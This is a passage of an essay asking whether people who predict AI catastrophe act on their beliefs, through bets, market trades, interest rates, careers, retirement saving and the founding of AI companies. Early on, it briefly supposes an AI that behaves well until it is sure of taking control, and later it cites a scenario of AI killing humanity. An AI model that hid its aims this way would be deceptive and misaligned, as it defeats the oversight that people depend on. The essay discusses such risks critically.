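One person told Cowen on X that AIs would already control all infrastructure by the time any humans started to worry about a takeover. Cowen replied that the speaker is a human who is already worried. It would be strange to see the danger early and assume that nobody else will, even as cyberattacks and other incidents pile up. He calls the position absurd, though not strictly self-contradictory.

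He is right that a doomer shouldn't rule out a visible crisis. Markets can respond to the threat of annihilation while it is happening. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish mention a study of the Cuban missile crisis in which companies did worse if their headquarters were in cities that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit.

But a doomer can expect a sudden end without claiming to be an oracle. An AI system that wanted to take control would have a reason to behave well until it was sure to win, and if it did, other people might see little further evidence of the danger. Cowen also assumes that people who become convinced of the danger will sell their shares. Most people who are already convinced have kept theirs, because they expect a boom first. New converts might do the same, and then the puts would not pay off.

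The excuse about timing is weaker. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists, took up several objections from Cowen's readers, including uncertainty about which shares to short and when. Cowen answers that anyone who doesn't know which shares to short can't think the risk is very systemic. A put on a whole index avoids the choice. On timing, he says worriers can buy one-year puts and renew them instead of finding contracts that last ten years.

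Renewing a put option each year protects against a sudden crash but not a slow decline. If an index fell 15% a year for four years, it would lose nearly half its value, yet someone who renewed each year at 30% below the current price would collect nothing. Longer contracts would cover such a decline, but they are scarce and cost more. Funds that hold VIX futures are also poorly suited to a long wait, because they have to keep replacing expiring contracts with new ones that usually cost more, so they steadily lose value in calm years. Someone who sees a 10% chance of very bad outcomes in the next four to twenty years therefore can't insure against them cheaply.

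Puts are also a poor test of belief in doom because they pay when a bubble bursts, so a person who thinks AI is overrated has more reason to buy them than most doomers do. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a similar wager between Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus). Remmelt wins $25,000 if the AI market crashes by the end of 2026, and otherwise pays $5,000. They defined a crash as low revenue at any two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business. Remmelt would win because AI companies had failed to sell their products, which is close to the opposite of what the people warning about AI in September 2026 fear.

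Cowen's challenge is still useful advice for one group, those who expect serious AI disasters that humanity survives. Someone who predicts several of these within a few years, and says market prices don't reflect them, should consider buying puts or be able to explain why not.

### A bet on the end of the world

The economist Bryan Caplan's test is a bet with the pessimist rather than a trade in the stock market. Caplan pays the pessimist in advance, because the pessimist couldn't collect any winnings after extinction.

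Caplan's best-known bet is with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the terms Yudkowsky wrote, given in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface on that date.

To find the break-even point, let p be the chance that AI ends the world by the deadline, and r the yearly return, after inflation, that the pessimist can earn on money. By 2030 the $100 would have grown to 100(1 + r)^13. The expected repayment is 200(1 − p). The two are equal when

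p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

| Real return available elsewhere | Chance of doom by 2030 at which the pessimist breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At 2%, for example, the pessimist could invest the $100 and have $129 in 2030. That is 65% of the $200 owed, so the bet makes money on average only if the chance of having to repay is below 65%. A doomer who gives a 10% or 20% chance of extinction by 2030 should normally turn the bet down, and Caplan couldn't call that inconsistent.

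The last row of the table shows why the bet is really a loan. Anyone who could earn 5.5% a year after inflation would double their money by 2030, and could repay Caplan even if the world were perfectly safe. Caplan himself regards the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either.

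Whether someone should take Caplan's $100 depends as much on their access to credit as on their beliefs, which is a serious problem for a test of belief. A person who owed money on a credit card at 10% above inflation should take it even if they thought extinction impossible, because paying off $100 of the debt would save them about $345 by 2030. A person with a p(doom) of 60% who could borrow from a bank at 2% should do that instead. The lender also has to trust the pessimist to keep enough money to repay, although a sincere pessimist would take the money in order to spend it. Collateral would protect the lender, but a pessimist who has to lock up $200 to borrow $100 ends up with less to spend.

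Yudkowsky's reasons for betting make the 2017 wager even weaker evidence. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a match of the board game Go and one on the presidential election, while Caplan had never lost a bet. So he asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, to exploit "Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities". He added that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". People read too much into a half-joking $100 loan when they cite it as proof that Yudkowsky puts his money behind his forecasts or gives doom by 2030 at least even odds.

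Another commenter described an older bet that matches Yudkowsky's views better, because it tests his forecast that an unaligned superintelligence would destroy the world. The commenter paid him $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates such a superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Leaving interest aside, that is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of having to pay is below 1%.

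In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports making a second bet that year, with Greg Colbourn. He paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date. These terms are much worse for the pessimist than Yudkowsky's were, because the bet has less than four years to run. Colbourn breaks even if the chance of doom by then is about 46%, assuming money earns 2%, and the implied interest rate is around 20% a year after inflation. He could probably have borrowed more cheaply, so his acceptance is better evidence of a high p(doom) than Yudkowsky's was. But he may also have thought the publicity was worth $250.

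Caplan goes on to say that he has never met a doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. The model of saving with logarithmic satisfaction can check this. Take a person with the same income Y in the four years before a deadline and the four years after, who cares equally about both if alive. If each borrowed dollar costs R dollars to repay, the best amount to spend before the deadline is

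Y(1 + 1/R) / (2 − p)

| Chance of extinction by the deadline | Best plan if loans cost nothing after inflation | Best plan if loans and savings carry 6% a year after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | borrow 5% of income | save 6% of income |
| 50% | borrow 33% | borrow 19% |
| 99% | borrow 98% | borrow 77% |

Caplan is right about people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who puts it at 99% by 2030 should try to borrow an amount equal to most of their income, though few lenders would lend that much. He is wrong about Hubinger, who puts doom at 10% over ten years and has no reason to borrow at realistic interest rates. A moderate loan makes sense for a selfish person who puts doom at 50%, though they are quite likely to survive to 2030 and have to repay it.

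Some worriers have found it easier to bet on how powerful AI will become, because both sides can expect to be alive when the bet is settled. Caplan describes one such bet in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but has not decided whether the change will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if it has happened by the end of 2044, under criteria that include a fourfold rise in world output.

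Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a larger wager, made in August 2026 by the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, and two others. They staked $60,000, including $10,000 from MacAskill, against $240,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The odds imply a 20% chance of such growth.

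The bet is large enough to show that MacAskill and his partners mean what they say about the speed of AI. But it is little evidence that they expect doom, because they collect nothing if everyone dies first. Someone with a high p(doom) should be more reluctant to take their side, since extinction before 2033 would remove some of the futures in which that side would otherwise win.

### What interest rates reveal

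Cowen also makes an argument that does not depend on how any doomer invests. Once people consider shorting the market, he wrote in 2024, they start to judge the doomers' forecasts by market prices, and prices "basically offer zero support" for them. If thousands of professional investors with money at stake see no catastrophe coming, perhaps the doomers are mistaken.

Chow and colleagues argue in an appendix that it is futile to extract forecasts about AI from share prices. A chipmaker's high share price could reflect hopes for safe AI, but it doesn't show how investors see the risk of extinction.

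The three economists look at real interest rates instead, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to die soon, or to be much richer soon, have less reason to save, so they would lend less and borrowers would have to offer more. The relationship is known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the economy's growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their spending steady over time. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes the annual risk of death. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, an economy growing at 2% has a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. In the data that Chow and colleagues use, real rates have never gone above 5%.

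The risk of extinction raises ρ by the annual probability of extinction. If all investors put that risk at 10% over ten years, the interest rate would rise from 3% to about 4%. At 50% it would be nearly 10%, and at 99% about 40%.

The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% when the economists first published the argument as a forum post in January 2023, and roughly 2.5% in 2025, still far below these levels. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, people who knew better could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety, or bet that rates would rise. They thought there was easily $1 trillion to be made in the US government bond market alone.

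These figures are good evidence that investors as a group don't put the chance of extinction within a decade at 50%, but we can't infer from them whether investors put it at 10%. A 10% chance would add only about one percentage point to the predicted rate, and the formula missed the 2022 rate by more than that even without AI included.

The economists have since turned the post into a paper, and other researchers now cite a 2026 version. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), that version adds evidence from many countries that real interest rates are higher where people expect faster growth. The 2026 version also allows that AI could lower real rates by making people less sure of their future incomes, so that they save more as a precaution.

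Precautionary saving matters for doomers who expect a visible crisis. The forum post notes that a disaster that destroys wealth but leaves people alive probably lowers real interest rates, because people save to prepare for it. If Cowen is right that disasters of this kind would come before doom in most scenarios, fear of AI could push rates both up and down, and a normal rate would be weak evidence that people aren't worried.

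The effect of growth on interest rates is uncertain too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brought new goods that nobody can buy today, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save more now to afford them later. Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions in two papers, as Blockworks' newsletter The Breakdown reported in 2026. In one, discussed earlier, households race to own a share of the AI economy, which drives interest rates up. In the other, AI automates most human labour and raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero.

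Andrews and Farboodi measured US government bond yields in the weeks around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise if better AI makes investors expect either doom or explosive growth. On average they fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI closer.

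The statistical evidence is fairly strong for a window of three weeks on either side of a release and weaker for six. If the result is real, investors take AI seriously enough to affect assets with no direct link to it, but it is much less clear what they believe about it. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. In the second case, thirty releases would have lowered that yearly chance by about 3 percentage points in total, which is hard to believe given how fast AI improved over the period.

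Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. For example, AI may move wealth to people who save more of it, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. To separate the chance of extinction from other causes, they also compare an ordinary government bond with an inflation-linked one that matures on the same day. Both would be worthless if everyone were dead, so a change in the chance of extinction can't by itself alter the ratio of their prices. At longer maturities, the ratio did change around the releases, so something other than fear of extinction affected prices.

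A more basic objection to reading p(doom) from interest rates is that an investor who knew the truth might have no way to profit from it. Suppose someone knows that AI will kill everyone in 2030 and bets on a rise in real rates. The bet pays only if many other people reach the same conclusion and cut their saving early enough for the investor to enjoy the winnings.

The investor also can't rely on selling the position to another informed investor. An asset that pays out the day after everyone dies is worthless to whoever holds it on the last day, so no informed buyer would want it the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the present. In most markets, informed traders correct a wrong price because they get paid for it. Here they would do better to spend more on themselves, but no single person, however rich, can spend enough to move a world market. That would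 take something like tens of millions of ordinary savers. Professional fund managers don't correct the price either. A commenter on the appendix about share prices points out that clients reward them for choosing good investments, and that nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

This objection is convincing for extinction but weaker for an AI boom, since investors who foresaw the demand for AI chips made a lot of money without waiting for the economy to be transformed. So a low real interest rate mostly shows that ordinary savers don't expect to die soon, and it doesn't refute a doomer who disagrees with them. Cowen's puts, like a bet on interest rates, pay off only if other investors get scared while there is still time to spend the money.

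## How have people who expect catastrophe changed their lives?

Bets and investments are weak evidence of what doomers believe, so the critics' case depends mostly on how doomers live. Some have left careers and risked large sums, while others have changed almost nothing. Career changes are the easiest to check, because resignations are public and sometimes mean giving up a known amount of money. For pensions and plans for children, the only evidence is usually what the person says.

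### Jobs and equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. The refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). Its author, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, isn't a neutral source, since he and Kokotajlo both helped write the scenario *AI 2027*.

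The $2 million was a smaller sacrifice for Kokotajlo if he believed his own warnings, which makes his refusal better evidence that he did. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, so if he had meant to keep the money for old age, he would expect to enjoy it in only one future in five. A believer is therefore more likely to give up long-term wealth than someone who is pretending. He could also have refused on principle, since plenty of people dislike gagging clauses. Still, a man who talked up the danger to make OpenAI's products look powerful would hardly have risked $2 million for the right to criticize OpenAI.

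Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026. Alexander estimates that they were probably worth millions, which is plausible for a company about to go public. Resigning wasn't clearly the right choice for someone who expected catastrophe. Gioino reports that Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and that Soares advised him to consider organizing his colleagues instead. Soares now says he is "super glad" that Coxon ignored him.

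Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI full-time. He was 75, so he gave up much less of a career than Coxon did at 27. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning, turned to activism the same year and, by Alexander's account, said he regretted his life's work. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on alignment. He has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, so both his critics and his defenders can use his career as evidence.

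Less famous people have changed their career plans too. *Dispatches from the present*, in The Point, describes a friend of the writer who studied physics and mathematics, then trained in medicine because he thought it was a better way to help people. In 2022 he dropped out to do research on pandemic prevention and AI. He put the chance that AI would cause extinction within a decade at roughly 10%. Those odds would give a selfish student almost no reason to abandon a degree, but someone who chose medicine to help people might well think he could help more elsewhere.

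A moderate doomer should change their work more than other parts of their life, because work is where they can do something about the danger. But it is hard to tell whether a career change is a sacrifice or self-interest, because jobs in AI safety can be interesting and well paid. A mathematician who moves to Berkeley to take one may not be giving up much.

### Hunger strikes and arrests

In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. Police have arrested members of Stop AI, a San Francisco Bay Area protest group, for chaining themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters. Wennerberg says some members of the group lived in homeless shelters when they moved to Oakland to campaign.

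It's hard to see why anyone would go hungry or get arrested, with no salary or shares in return, over a danger they had made up. Wennerberg writes that nobody would accuse Stop AI's activists of not really believing in the apocalypse. But very few doomers protest in this way, and the activists' sincerity doesn't show that a lab employee who gives the same forecast is sincere. Staying at home is also weak evidence against a doomer's sincerity, since they may simply doubt that a hunger strike would change a company's plans.

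### Retirement savings

Soares is the best-known doomer who has stopped saving for old age. He opened his retirement account while working at Google, which he left for MIRI in 2014, and he said on a podcast in 2026 that he hadn't paid into it for a decade. Americans normally can't pay into a former employer's 401(k), so the idle account proves little by itself. His more general statement, "I do not save for retirement right now," is stronger evidence.

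He had given the same account a year earlier to Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, gave Wong a similar reason. Hendrycks expects the world to be fully automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people are still around. His forecast of full automation is separate from the possibility of doom.

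A whole organization may have done something similar. In the Effective Altruism Forum post about pensions mentioned earlier, the writer recalls an alignment researcher saying at a London party in summer 2022 that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The account is secondhand, and the writer admits to a "so so" memory. If it's accurate, the staff behaved sensibly, since the minimum workplace pension in Britain normally comes with an employer contribution.

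Liron Shapira, a tech entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, has changed his finances less. He puts the chance of doom at 50% by 2050. By doom he means a future with less value than the present, which is broader than extinction. In a 2026 interview, *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, he said he is more comfortable spending money early in life than he would otherwise be. He called this "not a huge shift", because he is also planning for the case in which he needs to retire.

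The two-period model of saving gives a rough check on whether these reactions fit the odds people state. It starts with someone who would save 15% of their income if there were no danger.

| Who | Stated chance of doom | What they do about saving | Model's rate if the danger ends with the forecast period | Model's rate if it continues for 30 years until retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | over 50% in ten years | saves nothing | 8.1% or less | 2.2% or less |
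| Shapira | 50% by 2050 | saves, but spends somewhat more now | 8.1% | 6.9% |
| The friend in The Point | about 10% in ten years | was considering not saving | 13.7% | 11.4% |

Soares's choice fits his forecast well if he thinks the danger will last, but goes further than self-interest requires if he doesn't. Shapira has probably adjusted too little, since the model implies he should cut his saving by about half. The friend in The Point would be overreacting if he stopped saving altogether, unless he also expected survivors to have no use for savings. Doomers can do either more or less than their beliefs require, though critics usually assume they do less.

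Forum replies are similarly mixed. Several people who replied to the post about pensions said they did pay into one. An Australian replied that after Google's and OpenAI's announcements of February 2024, he or she regretted every contribution. In November 2026 Annapurna asked LessWrong readers whether they had stopped saving, started working less or hurried through a bucket list. The first two people to answer had done none of these things. One was trying to be more careful with money, because he expected strange times even if things went well. The other argued that anyone who expects AI to create a permanent underclass should try to avoid falling into it, which is a reason to keep saving.

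One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum gave an unusually full list of changes. Over a few months, they had come to expect advanced AI about 20 years sooner, which they likened to receiving a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, took antidepressants, moved towards a career in AI, threw more parties and donated only to efforts to reduce existential risk. They spent more freely but still saved for retirement, so asking only about their pension would have missed the other changes.

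### Children and bunkers

Shapira had children after he became a doomer. He met Yudkowsky's arguments at about 20 and is now 38. He recommends doing important things sooner if the world may end, but makes an exception for having a family. A holiday or a luxury gives its full value at once, so it makes sense to bring it forward. Children take about two decades to grow up whenever their parents start, so he thinks people might as well have them when they otherwise would have. Other people worried about AI have chosen not to have children, like the commenter on Mowshowitz's advice who didn't want any children they had to die early.

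The warnings of September 2026 spread this worry well beyond AI researchers. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) reported for CNN on parents who wondered whether AI would end humanity before their children grew up. They already had children by then, so we can learn little from their fear about whether people who expect extinction have fewer children.

Reports of bunkers are poor evidence that people expect extinction. In 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, described a stockpile that included guns and gold. Futurism's *Just in Case* groups him with other "bunker-building, AGI-seeking billionaires" such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) Zuckerberg isn't a doomer, so his shelter doesn't show whether doomers are sincere. After Coxon's resignation, The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning*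 (2026) reported that tech workers were also buying bunkers.

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues that he planned to build a bunker, according to the journalist Karen Hao's reporting, as retold by Hetzner and Ivanova (2025). One researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed building AGI would bring about "literally a rapture". But Sutskever said the bunker was needed because governments would want the technology, so his stated fear was of other people rather than extinction.

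Guns, gold and shelters can help in a war, a pandemic or a riot, but they would be of little use against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone. In a passage Wennerberg quotes from *AI 2027*, an AI kills most people with bioweapons and then sends drones after the few survivors, including "preppers in bunkers". A person who buys a bunker therefore probably expects a disaster that some people can survive. For the same reason, doomers who don't buy one aren't being inconsistent.

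### Lives that look the same

Many believers admit that their lives have changed little. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* takes short timelines seriously. Thinking about them has made its writer appreciate ordinary life more, but the writer intends "to carry on as normal", because normal is "more than enough for me".

During a single phone call, the writer in The Point was shocked to hear the 10% figure from a trusted friend, and decided that the friend knew far more about AI and that it was right to think disaster more likely than before. The writer then tried to work out what one person should do about it, could think of nothing, and went for a run.

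Most people who expect catastrophe may carry on as before. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) points out that people who agree with such statements go to work as usual and use the machines they fear. Answering a pollster commits respondents to nothing, and this question, as reported, gave no time frame, so few respondents may have thought about it for long. Still, if people with no AI company to promote can say that doom is likely and then carry on as before, a lab employee who does the same is not necessarily marketing.

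### Why a few cases can't settle it

Journalists write about doomers who do something striking, not those who pay into a pension as usual. Fortune, for example, ran a headline about Soares's retirement account. The known cases therefore exaggerate how much doomers change their lives, and it's hard to tell by how much without knowing how many doomers there are.

Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no tie to a company. Over half, around 800 people, gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. By comparison, The Atlantic described the retirement saving of two prominent doomers. The survey results Alexander reports cover only opinions. To find out whether belief affects conduct, researchers would also have to ask about saving,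 children and job changes, and then compare people who gave high estimates with similar people who gave low ones.

Soares's podcast remark that he doesn't save for retirement is a self-report, which makes it much weaker evidence than a resignation. He gives up nothing by saying it, and he has a reason to want to look consistent because he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Still, there's no particular reason to think he is lying.

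A changed life is also stronger evidence of sincerity than an unchanged life is of insincerity. Suppose, for illustration, that one sincere doomer in ten stops saving, but only one pretender in a hundred does. A critic who initially thinks a doomer is equally likely to be sincere or not should become 91% confident of sincerity on learning that the doomer has stopped saving. If the doomer still saves as usual, the critic's confidence should fall only from 50% to 48%, because most sincere doomers save as usual too. The answer to Bloom's question about the professor's pension could therefore have been strong evidence that a moderate doomer was sincere, but only very weak evidence that the doomer was not.

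### Should a believer be terrified?

Wennerberg and Bernstein care more about how calm doomers sound than about what they do. Wennerberg finds Stop AI's activists easier to relate to than researchers who write measured posts, because the activists seem to him to have gone a little mad.

Wennerberg also tries to answer Bernstein's question about the state of mind behind Shlegeris's post. He thinks the researchers believe that taking the danger seriously means keeping a cool head and studying the problem. He also suspects that they secretly enjoy their role, since there is some glory in fighting an evil machine army. His evidence is mostly literary, such as the champagne party in the "good ending" of one of the forecasters' scenarios. He may be right about some of them, but people can enjoy a role and still believe in the danger, as many soldiers and firefighters presumably do.

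People who face a high chance of dying soon don't necessarily live in terror. A man of 86 has about a 10% chance of dying within the year, and men of that age aren't generally terrified. He has had a long life and expects his grandchildren to outlive him, whereas a doomer of 30 doesn't expect to grow old or have grandchildren who outlive him. But the older man has also had time to get used to the idea, and so have many doomers. Shapira has lived with Yudkowsky's arguments for 18 years, and Bernstein was reading a post by someone who had long been familiar with the prospect.

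In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky gave three reasons for his calm, while warning that they probably wouldn't help anyone else. One is a novelist's distaste for cliché. He thinks a bad writer would have a character go mad as the world ends, and he decided at about the age of nine not to become that sort of character. He also reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him, and he thinks people who dramatise their own despair are making it about themselves.

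The last reason is a decision to stay sane, which he compares to how he sometimes gets out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds, and lets the picture turn into movement. It feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He thinks people can break down in the same way, by telling themselves that a breakdown would be only natural and then acting it out. So he refuses to make a breakdown part of his plans. He insists that this is different from lying to himself about what will happen, and his forecast remains just as bleak.

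Yudkowsky accepts that a change of attitude can't remove some kinds of suffering, which he compares to the pain of a hand on a hot stove. He rejects stupid or dramatic behaviour, and he has a good practical reason, because a breakdown wouldn't make anyone safer. Critics may still suspect that a man who can decide how to react to the end of the world doesn't fully believe in it. Nobody else can check his description of his own mind.

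Some readers of *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* thought it explained something that needed no explanation. One argued in the comments that people don't normally go insane when they expect disaster, though he admitted he hadn't done any research. Another suggested that our ancestors must often have faced the loss of their whole tribe, and that those who fell apart would have done worse, which is plausible but untested. A better objection was that the end of the world is so far outside normal experience that it's unclear what a sane response would be. The reader who raised it was told to "Stay still, die quietly" until he thought of a better plan.

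A lecturer at Smith College, who teaches a course that covers reasons for pessimism about AI, wrote that his students ask why he doesn't just have as much fun as possible. He tells them that for a man of his age and wealth, this would mean going to Thailand for sex and drugs, which they find "icky".

Shapira takes the challenge more literally. His interviewer, Peter Clarke, complained that nobody acts as if doom were likely, and described a five-hour AI summit at which speakers spent at most five minutes on possible harm to humanity. Shapira replied that the people who lead AI companies are those who have decided it is moral to do so. A summit of such people is therefore a poor place to look for anyone who fears catastrophe. Shapira finds it hard to think of ways his own daily habits should differ from those of someone who expects to die at the usual age and humanity to live on, but he said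 he was open to suggestions.

Soares borrows his answer from C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay "On Living in an Atomic Age". Lewis argued that if the bomb comes, people should be doing ordinary human things such as playing tennis, not cowering. According to Gioino, Soares adds that they should also be lobbying their governments for nonproliferation treaties. Soares's version answers the critics better than Lewis's because it includes fighting the danger without requiring anyone to be miserable.

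Other doomers aren't calm. One LessWrong user wrote about having nightmares after they stopped being convinced by the usual reasons for doubting that language models would lead to superintelligence. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes the prospect of an early death as more crushing because its author had hoped that medicine would let people live for thousands of years. Wong's article in The Atlantic calls the industry's apocalyptic voices "more panicked", which is almost the opposite of Wennerberg's complaint.

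Some of the calm also takes effort. *Feelings about the end of the world* describes its author's effort not to dwell on the fear for too long, because doing so might permanently damage the ability to enjoy life and get work done. Someone who felt no fear would have no reason to do this, though a critic could call it avoidance, and from the outside it would be hard to tell apart from indifference.

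Doomers who write for the public also have a reason to hide any fear they have. A forecaster who wants officials to read a report will do better by presenting charts than by screaming. In his own comparison, Wennerberg finds it completely believable that Stop AI's members mean what they say, but he also thinks they may have been driven mad.

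## Is it hypocritical to build, sell or use AI while warning that it may kill everyone?

A doomer's work might matter to everyone, whereas whether they pay into a pension matters to hardly anyone else. Whether the work is hypocritical depends on exactly what they warn against. Someone who says that nobody should build superintelligence is a hypocrite if they build it, but someone who says that nobody should build it carelessly is a hypocrite only if they are careless too.

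### What the founders said and what they built

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and later that year he co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, the philosopher and historian Émile Torres sets such warnings beside the companies that followed. Altman sounded more cheerful once he had a successful product, and in 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. By November 2026 he was warning again. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*,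 also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Musk has called advanced AI the "biggest existential threat". In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI.

Dario Amodei has been warning about AI and building it for longer than most. Alexander reproduces part of a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not yet work in technology, discussed strategy on AI risk with Yudkowsky and others. He later helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 as OpenAI's vice president of research, according to The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). In 2021 he and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman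 AI would do civilization-level damage, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. In September he called on the industry to slow down. On 19 November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Torres argues that doomers have done more to speed up AI than the people who openly want it as fast as possible, and compares the doomers to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then offers to be captain. Even Yudkowsky helped speed up AI by co-founding a conference called the Singularity Summit in 2006 with the investor Peter Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010, asked Thiel for money afterwards, and got $1.85 million to start DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who ranks AI above nuclear war as a threat, invested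 early in DeepMind and later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic.

The founders believed the technology was dangerous and built it anyway. Whether that makes them hypocrites depends on how good their reasons were.

### The case for building it anyway

Amodei gives the fullest defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He argues that a fair number of companies and states can build powerful AI, so others will build it if careful people refuse. He had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

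Amodei also says that the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so building AI isn't like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", as people imagine. A careful company can make its own models safer, and he thinks it can also make its rivals' models safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

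Researchers also need capable models to study. Amodei thinks the pause that Musk and others asked for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could hardly deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

A final reason to build AI despite the danger is its potential benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

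On this account, Amodei isn't doing what he warns against, because he warns against building AI too fast and without safeguards. But the defence works only if his company changes the outcome, is more careful than the rivals it displaces, and doesn't speed everyone up too much.

Some invented numbers show how these conditions interact. Suppose the chance of extinction is 20% if a careless company reaches superintelligence first, and 10% if a careful one does. A new, careful company with a 30% chance of getting there first lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17%. But if its arrival also makes every company hurry, and this adds 4 percentage points to the risk whichever company gets there first, the total is 21%, which is higher than if the careful company had never been founded. Nobody can measure these quantities, but there is some evidence about each of them.

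### Would someone else have built it?

The claim that others would build AI anyway was weakest for the earliest founders. When Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010, few investors took human-level AI seriously. Altman has said that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable. Without those first companies, the race might have started years later. By the time Anthropic started in 2021, DeepMind and OpenAI were both well established, and when xAI started in 2023, it was hard to argue that progress depended on it.

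Torres has a point, since people who said the race was inevitable helped to make it so, and each company that joined made that excuse truer for the next. Torres also finds it plausible that there would be no race without the doomers. That seems too strong, because deep learning was becoming useful and profitable for reasons that had nothing to do with Yudkowsky. Whatever the founders did in 2010, Anthropic couldn't end the race now by closing.

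Still, "someone else would do it" is a poor excuse by itself. A guard who takes a bribe can't defend himself by saying that the next guard would have taken it. A founder who uses this excuse also has to do the job better than whoever would otherwise have done it.

### Are the worried companies more careful?

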